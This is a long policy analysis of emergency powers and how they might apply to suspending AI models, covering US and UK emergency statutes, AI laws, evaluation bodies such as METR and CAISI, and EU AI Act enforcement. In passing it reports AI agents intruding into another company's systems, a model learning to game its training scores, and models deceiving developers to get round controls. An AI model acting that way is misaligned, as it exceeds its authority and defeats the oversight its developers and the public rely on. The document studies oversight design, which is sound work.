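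Ackerman thinks the Roman model would not work today, because consuls served for only a year anyway, while a modern country is unlikely to replace its elected leader during a crisis. Ferejohn and Pasquino observe that modern democracies mostly pass ordinary statutes that give the executive temporary special powers. Under such statutes, the same people often declare the emergency and act on it, so the rules for reviewing and ending it matter more.

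### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American constitutional lawyer Ackerman expected further attacks and feared that each would lead to permanent limits on liberty. His proposal lets the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority of the legislature extends it for two or three months. After that, a two-month renewal needs 60% of the votes, the next needs 70%, and every later one needs 80%.

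If all 100 members of a chamber voted, 41 opponents could end the emergency at the first renewal, 31 at the second and 21 from then on. A government could not avoid the rule by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another, because the required majority would fall only gradually, on the same timetable.

Opponents need information to use this veto sensibly, and the executive has a motive to hide its mistakes from them. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each renewal. He found only one existing rule of this kind, in Ethiopia's constitution, which sets up an inquiry board during an emergency. Within a month, the board must publish the names of people arrested and the reasons for their arrest. It can recommend, but not order, that the government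 correct inhumane treatment.

South Africa has a simpler version of the rising majorities. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months. Each further extension needs 60% of the National Assembly. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes.

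One objection to Ackerman's scheme is that votes measure political support rather than danger. He criticises Poland's constitution because it allows only one extension, of 60 days, even if the danger continues. An 80% rule could also end emergency powers while the danger continues, if a fifth of the legislators had partisan reasons to vote no. Ackerman answers that repeated, devastating attacks would still produce the necessary majority. That is plausible for bombings, which everyone can see, but less so for a danger known mainly from secret intelligence or technical tests.

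Ackerman also considers the objection that if an emergency procedure is convenient, officials will use it for middling crises. He accepts the risk because he doubts that judges alone can restrain governments if attacks become frequent.

### How Congress lost its power to end an emergency

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency and specifies which statutory powers he will use. Presidents often choose powers from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets them freeze assets and block transactions. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president decides whether a threat meets that description.

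A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. This has proved a weak limit, since the president is also the one who wants the powers. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Letting a legislature decide by simple majority may not help much either. Ackerman notes that Israel's parliament can renew an emergency every year this way, and that the country had been in one since its foundation.

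The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court made such resolutions unusable in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. Officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, and the House of Representatives had vetoed their decision, as a statute allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president for signature or veto.

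Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress now needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote, up from 51 before *Chadha*. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Ackerman's plan would instead require large majorities to continue an emergency.

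In 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress did end the covid emergency in 2023, but that time the president signed the resolution.

The 1976 Act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored this requirement for decades. The Act sets deadlines for voting on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025, House leaders avoided a vote on one of the tariff emergencies by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days.

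The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has proposed that programmes under IEEPA should end unless Congress approves them each year. This would restore some of the power Congress lost in *Chadha*.

### Emergency tariffs and their refunds

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most imports. A trade court ruled against the tariffs that May, but they stayed in force during the appeals. The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026, more than a year after the first of these tariffs took effect. It held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026).

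The court decided the case on what the statute lets a president do in an emergency, not on whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Judges are more comfortable with the first question because they can answer it from the text without second-guessing the president's judgment of the danger.

Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 requires no declared emergency, but it caps the tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Before the ruling, the president had relied on a power he could renew himself.

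Undoing the original tariffs has taken much longer than replacing them. By the summer, the government had processed refunds for about $100 billion of the roughly $166 billion it had collected, according to *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). A trade judge ordered refunds for every company that had paid, including those that had not sued. Government lawyers argued that the judge had overstepped his authority (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). In November, lawyers for the importers asked for automatic refunds for everyone eligible. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, describes the dispute as still open. A refund does not help a company that cut staff or closed because of the tariffs.

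### Britain's seven days and 30 days

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets much tighter limits. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent, and existing law is insufficient. They must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers can then make new ones, but must seek approval again.

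The Act also bars ministers from using the regulations to ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act. Courts can strike down regulations that exceed ministers' powers, and Parliament can amend the regulations or cancel them early.

| Arrangement | Who declares | Who acts | Who reviews | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, at the Senate's request | The dictator | Nobody formally during the term | After six months at most |
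| Ackerman's proposal | The executive, then the legislature | The executive | Opposition-led committees and courts | Lapses without a growing majority |
| US National Emergencies Act and IEEPA | The president | The president | Courts, mainly on the limits of the statute | Lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Ministers | Parliament and courts | Lapses after seven days without approval, or after 30 days |

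Approval is less of an obstacle in Britain than the table suggests, because a government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons. A bigger weakness is that ministers can use other laws instead of the Act, as they did for covid in 2020. They relied mainly on a 1984 public health law, which gave Parliament 28 days to approve urgent regulations, not counting days in recess. England's first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May.

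Ministers had a defensible legal reason for not using the 2004 Act, since it applies only where existing law is not enough. Even so, the strictest controls did not apply to the largest peacetime emergency in decades. A carefully limited emergency power restrains a government only if no looser power is available for the same purpose.

### Evidence from natural disasters

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score constitutions on six features. Three concern how hard it is to declare an emergency: who can declare it, who must agree and what events qualify. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

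Bjørnskov and Voigt used these scores to study natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Governments do not choose when an earthquake happens, so disasters offer a fairer comparison than riots or coups. They compared the number of people killed, after adjusting for the number affected, national income, type of government and other differences.

More people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. In severe disasters, governments with larger powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. The economists suspect that many governments use the powers for their own purposes, like silencing critics, instead of for rescue work.

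How hard it was to declare an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths. In other work, the same economists found that governments declare emergencies more often when doing so is easy. There was also some sign that deaths from earthquakes, floods and similar disasters rose faster with their size where emergencies were easy to declare.

This evidence supports narrow powers better than it supports any particular way of dividing them. The results were also much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which is puzzling because one would expect powers that caused deaths to do more harm when governments used them. Perhaps badly governed countries tend to write generous emergency clauses, so the clauses are partly a proxy for bad government. The study also measures constitutional text, so it would miss statutes like the American and British ones, and rescuing flood victims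 is quite unlike restricting a company's product.

### A court blocks a drilling ban

An order against an industry more closely resembles an order against an AI developer. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. In late May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month suspension of drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 wells, none of which had leaked.

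Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued on 7 June. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order. He thought the company would probably succeed in showing that the order was arbitrary, because the department had not explained why a fault on one rig justified stopping all the others, or why it set the cutoff at 500 feet.

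The judge was also troubled by how the department had used its experts. A report to the president recommended the ban, and its summary implied that outside engineers had reviewed that recommendation. They had reviewed only the report's safety proposals, and several publicly opposed a blanket ban. Officials who had already chosen the ban were also presenting the evidence for it, and the department's inspector general later traced the misleading wording to White House edits.

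On 8 July, an appeals court refused to revive the ban. Four days later, Salazar withdrew it and issued another with almost the same end date. The new order covered rigs based on the type of equipment they used instead of depth, and came with a much longer explanation. In practice, it stopped most of the same drilling. Salazar lifted it on 12 October, some weeks early.

The judge held the department in contempt for evading his ruling, but in 2012 the appeals court reversed him because the injunction had not forbidden a new order. This was only a partial defeat for judicial review, since the second order rested on better reasons and the department ended it when it thought the danger had passed. But drilling companies, though in theory free to drill for three weeks, had little reason to restart a rig while another ban was on its way. A court gives a company fairly weak protection if it can cancel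 an order but cannot limit its replacement.

### Design choices for AI

A power to suspend an AI model in an emergency could borrow five features from these cases.

A *stated trigger* tells the authority when it may act. It is a weak limit if the person who wants to act also judges whether the facts meet it, as under IEEPA. The wording also has to suit the danger. IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat would fit a model built in California poorly, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models relied on export controls instead. A better trigger might be a finding that a deployed model gives users a specified dangerous ability, or that it has taken unauthorised action outside its developer's systems.

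Naming the responsible officials keeps everyone from waiting for somebody else to act. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have, and he died ten days later. An AI statute should therefore name who issues the order and who issues it if that person is unavailable.

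*Automatic expiry* forces someone to decide whether an order should continue, and proposals such as a 72-hour order for AI depend on it. The American and Israeli cases suggest that who renews an order matters more than how long each order lasts. A legislature could hardly vote on individual models every two months, but a statute could adapt Ackerman's idea by requiring wider agreement as time passes. One official might suspend a model for three days, or for 30 with a second body's consent, and anything longer might need a court's approval. The law should also stop officials from extending an order by issuing a near-identical one without new evidence.

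*Fast review* helps the authority as well as the company it is usually said to protect. Suppose suspending a harmless model costs its users $2 million a day, while a dangerous one would do $100 million of damage on the first day if left running. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous and a correct review takes *d* days, suspending it before the review is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 2*d*(1 − *p*), so a faster review lets the authority justify suspension at a lower probability of danger.

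| Length of review | Suspend first if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 12% |
| 70 days | 58% |
| 365 days | 88% |

An authority can reasonably act on weak evidence if it knows a mistake will last only a week, but it would need to be nearly certain before acting if review takes as long as it did for the tariffs.

A separate body to establish the facts would make it harder to repeat what happened to the engineers' views in 2010. An AI evaluation body could publish its own finding, or send it directly to the court if publication would help attackers. Ackerman's committees have the same purpose, but he relies on political rivalry to produce honest scrutiny, whereas a technical body would need protected funding and staff.

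### When harm is faster than review

These features work best when an order comes before most of the harm is done and a mistaken order is easy to reverse. Neither condition always holds with AI.

If a model could do serious damage within hours, there is no time for a hearing, so the authority has to act first and accept review afterwards, as the UK Act allows. Some harm will happen too fast even for that. In July 2026 Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, an official with full emergency powers would not have known which company to order to act. Only controls the developer had already installed, or the victim's own defences, could have worked quickly enough.

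Irreversible steps are harder still, because an order that comes after a developer has published a model's weights cannot reverse the release. This is a reason to allow a short delay on limited evidence, since waiting a week does far less harm than a release that nobody can undo. It is also a reason not to let a single official order deletion, since the developer might have to train the model again if the order proved mistaken. An emergency order should normally suspend a model and preserve its weights securely, and leave any decision on deletion to a slower procedure.

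The danger is also more likely to outlast the order than in other emergencies. A flood recedes, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen will still be able to do so when the order expires. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covers restarting it. A temporary order therefore needs to lead either to a tested repair or to an ordinary proceeding that can restrict the model for longer. Otherwise, the authority must choose between releasing a model it still believes is dangerous and renewing the emergency order indefinitely.

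## AI laws and evaluation bodies: who may examine and who may act

An emergency order needs an authority with the legal power to issue it. Outside the European Union, few countries have given anyone this power over AI models, although many have set up bodies to test them. In a 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues looked for duties and institutions in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. In another study that year, Perez checked whether each of forty laws, standards and company policies, including American and Chinese ones, contains a binding requirement to stop anything.

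### Eleven jurisdictions with evaluation bodies, one with power

For the twenty-jurisdiction study, five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read statutes, decrees, guidance and strategies, and did not accept news reports or summaries as evidence. They used an eight-step test to decide whether a document dealt closely enough with general-purpose AI, and 101 documents passed. AI tools helped them extract provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a subject as absent only if they had completed the search and found no provision. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

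Only 22% of the provisions identified are in binding law. The share is even lower for evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are binding. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, while thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure.

South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU that the study's detailed count lists as placing a binding evaluation duty on model developers, under Article 30 of its new AI act. The study's summary leaves out this exception and says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.

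Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The bodies in the UK, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France have no enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU the gap is one of authority rather than capability. Their coding supports the claim about authority better than the claim about capability, because they recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. Some of the bodies without enforcement powers may also lack the means to test a frontier model properly.

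The study also covers law on paper, which can understate or overstate the effect rules have in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Canada, by contrast, an expert said the voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Some governments that lack power over AI developers use the powers they already hold over their own suppliers or the firms they supervise. Japan requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to pass tests before release and again after a major update. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank tells financial firms in its guidance to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. These rules have some force, but only over those suppliers and supervised firms. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted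 bills with mandatory duties for developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

### Seven binding stops

Perez counted a provision as a binding stop if it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that it can be halted. Seven of his forty instruments contain at least one such provision: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

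Under the Californian law, an intervention can be as limited as revoking one licence. If a company licenses its AI system to someone who alters it so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

The ratio of seven to forty depends partly on how Perez counted. He counts thirteen state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none requires a company to end a conversation. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28. Another twelve of the forty are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which have no legal force. Binding stops are therefore less rare among national AI laws than the ratio of seven to forty suggests.

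These provisions are narrow, though. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older South Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. In the EU, that task falls to the organisations using the system, and no public authority can do it for them. The EU also has the only binding provision aimed at a general-purpose model itself. The other provisions mostly allow for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

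Both studies leave out laws that a government might use in practice. Schwab and colleagues excluded national security, and Perez considered only instruments written mainly to govern AI. Neither approach would cover an export-control power like the one the United States used against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Triggers in China, South Korea and Vietnam

| Law | Trigger | Authority | What it can order |
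|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | A provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the breach, or the circumstances are serious | The regulators responsible, among them the Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (July 2026) | The same | Cybersecurity, industry and other regulators | An end to the service |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
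| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (January 2026) | An investigation finds a breach of the act's safety duties | The Minister of Science and ICT | Measures to end or correct the breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (March 2026) | A serious incident | The competent state agency | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |

China combines the powers to inspect and intervene. Providers covered by the 2023 measures must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, so regulators see a service early, and they can suspend it later. The 2026 measures, which cover AI that imitates human companionship, require providers themselves to limit functions or stop the service if they discover a major security threat, and to keep the records.

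Perez finds that the Chinese rules serve mainly to control information. For instance, a provider must stop generating illegal content but doesn't have to be able to halt the model. Fines under the 2026 measures are capped at 200,000 yuan (under $30,000), so a large developer would have more reason to fear losing the service than paying the fine.

South Korea's older act has the clearest emergency trigger of the group, but any central agency can use it and none has special responsibility for it. Perez doubts that such a dispersed power could meet a real emergency. The newer act gives the job to one minister, who can demand data or send investigators when someone reports or suspects a breach. That takes longer, and the minister "may" issue an order but does not have to. South Korea's evaluation body could presumably report a breach like anyone else, which would be a rudimentary way to hand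 its findings to the minister.

Vietnam comes closest to a complete sequence. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible agency verifies the report and can order a suspension if it considers one necessary, whether or not the developer has already acted. The weakness is that these steps usually begin only after someone has been harmed. The authorities can also act on a risk of serious harm from systems that were already running when the law took effect, which gives them more room to act early against those systems than against new ones, but this power lasts only for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

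### Access by agreement in London and Washington

The two best-known evaluation bodies depend on developers' consent. The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 and gave it that name in early 2025. It tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It also runs human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could achieve without it. Schwab and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, it had no statutory mandate and tested the models that companies chose to submit. It can publish its findings but cannot make a developer change anything.

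CAISI's access has a similar basis. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The Commerce Department renamed and reorganised the institute in 2025, and the agreements carried over. By May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined. The executive order of June 2026 directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

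What these bodies can publish depends on how they obtained the model. In 2025 CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need permission because anyone can download the models' weights. Testing an unreleased model generally does require the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors usually receive non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can then influence an assessment's timing and scope, and whether its results are published. A public body has more standing than a small nonprofit, but it too may hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test.

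Still, both institutes have influence. Developers want their expertise, especially on weapons and cyberattacks, where governments have secret information that companies lack. Developers also have reason to stay on good terms with a government that can buy their products or restrict them under other laws. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 showed that informal pressure from Washington can be enough to hold back a model. But a delay by request has no stated trigger or expiry date, and the company has no order to challenge in court, so developers have fewer protections than they would under a formal power. The evaluators, lacking that power, also avoid some of the burdens of a regulator.

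### Incident reports in California and New York

US states have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to disclose information. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, including deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model. These incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

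In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary. If a developer fails to report, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

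New York rewrote its law in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks and can take possession of a failing one, but it will have no comparable power over an AI model.

Neither law lets the recipient of a report interrupt a model during or after an incident, as Perez points out, and the only injunction available under SB 53 protects whistleblowers. An official who received an alarming report could call the developer or pass the report to the federal government, but CAISI could not order a halt either. The Commerce Department might again use export controls, but no rule connects a state report to that decision.

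People may still learn from the reports, although the reporting thresholds limit how much. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found that neither requires developers to report near misses or provides for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Developers therefore do not have to give the kind of early warning that NASA's reporting system collects from pilots.

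### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

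Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Other responses were less firm. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. On 29 September, executives of these four companies, as well as Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have an independent external auditor or evaluator, which is a weaker promise than employee-like access. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no provision for halting a model.

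Anthropic has moved furthest. By mid-October it had given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. News coverage differed on how free they were. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that the company could not veto their conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that it could require redactions.

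The first results, in November, showed that both were right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

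On 16 November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

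Mowshowitz quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its report. Apollo must leave out anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The limit on publishing what employees say may make them more willing to talk, but it also means Apollo can't publish an employee's warning that no document supports unless OpenAI confirms it.

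### Who pays the evaluators

There is no common answer yet to who may inspect AI models and who may intervene. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no settled funding system and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success beyond any evaluation fees.

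METR raises money separately, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

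Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, which addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a developer. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits.

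Conflicts of interest can be social as well as financial. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. However, few people understand frontier models, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends in the industry might leave few competent evaluators.

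### How much publicity can achieve

Inspection can improve safety even if nobody has the power to make a developer act on the findings. A developer does not want to release a model that attacks its customers, so it may fix a fault as soon as someone finds it. Brundage and colleagues write that users, insurers, investors and legislators all need reliable information about AI companies. After reading an evaluator's conclusions, an insurer might raise its price, or a hospital might choose another model, without waiting for a regulator.

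Developers sometimes restrain themselves when they learn of a danger. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued developing the model under tighter isolation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some of a model's training in February, after finding that the model had learned to game its scoring, and had frozen some training environments in April. It had not told the public about either step at the time. An on-site evaluator with the right to publish might have reported both within weeks.

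METR's November work is the best test so far of what publicity adds. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed one of Anthropic's own early-warning thresholds. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported to a general audience that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Few companies would have volunteered either point so plainly, and outsiders probably could not have established either without access.

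Yet in all these cases the developer decided what to do next, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues consider evaluators insufficient. Gyges goes further, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The Decoder reports that Amodei himself, in an earlier essay, called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency able to block or pull dangerous models.

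Publicity is also weakest against some of the worst risks. Customers may leave a product that harms them, but they have less reason to leave one that serves them well and endangers strangers, and they cannot boycott a model that a company uses only internally. A developer that fears falling behind its rivals may accept some bad press. Publicity puts the most pressure on companies that let evaluators in, which could make other companies slower to do the same.

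Voluntary inspection may still lead to binding requirements. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began by agreement with the banks, and statutes later made it binding. A modest next step would be a legal duty to respond to inspectors, like the FAA's duty to respond to the NTSB. No American AI law required Anthropic or any public official to respond when METR suggested that the company's models might have crossed a warning line.

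## The European Union's combined powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has given one institution the power both to examine AI models and to act on what it finds. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission entrusts this work to its AI Office, and the Act's references to the Office are references to the Commission. If the Commission withdraws a model after the Office's staff test it, the same institution has examined the model, judged the result and chosen the remedy.

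These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Act also covers AI systems, for which the Commission shares enforcement with national authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin 2026) calls this arrangement hybrid.

### From an alert to a fine

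The procedure can begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. That category covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have extra duties to assess and reduce risks. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

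An alert permits the Commission to act but does not require it to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a response. The Commission can also act on its own initiative, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

| Article | Step | Ground | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel sends an alert | Suspected risk at EU level, or a model that belongs in the systemic-risk category | The Commission must inform the AI Board before acting on the alert |
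| 91 | The Commission requests information | It needs the information to assess compliance | The panel can ask for a request to help its own work |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | The Office must first consult the Board |
| 93 | The Commission requests measures, up to withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The Office must inform the Board |
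| 101 | The Commission fines the developer | An intentional or negligent breach or refusal | The developer can respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine |

Each member government has a representative on the AI Board, but the Board cannot veto any of these steps.

A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without meeting that condition.

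*Article 93* covers the interventions. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. It can also ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no condition on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model beyond the general one that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires the Commission to have more evidence to demand a safety fix than to take the model off the market. A court would probably narrow that gap, since EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

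### Requests that a developer cannot freely refuse

These measures are mandatory, although the Act says that the Commission may "request" them. Under Article 101, a developer that fails to comply with one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing to give information or access to a model.

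A request for withdrawal is therefore close to an order, but it works only if the developer obeys. A company that earns more from a model than the largest possible fine might prefer to pay the fine. Regulators often prevent this with a daily penalty that runs until the company complies. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that creates the power covers only fines. The Commission could presumably repeat the procedure and fine a company again for continuing to refuse.

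The softer wording also leaves room for negotiation. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A fix agreed within a week may protect people better than a withdrawal that the developer fights for months. But outsiders might find it hard to tell a good settlement from a lenient one, because only the Commission would have examined the case.

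### The developer's right to reply

Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) takes its protections from an older law on product inspections, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to respond before taking it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

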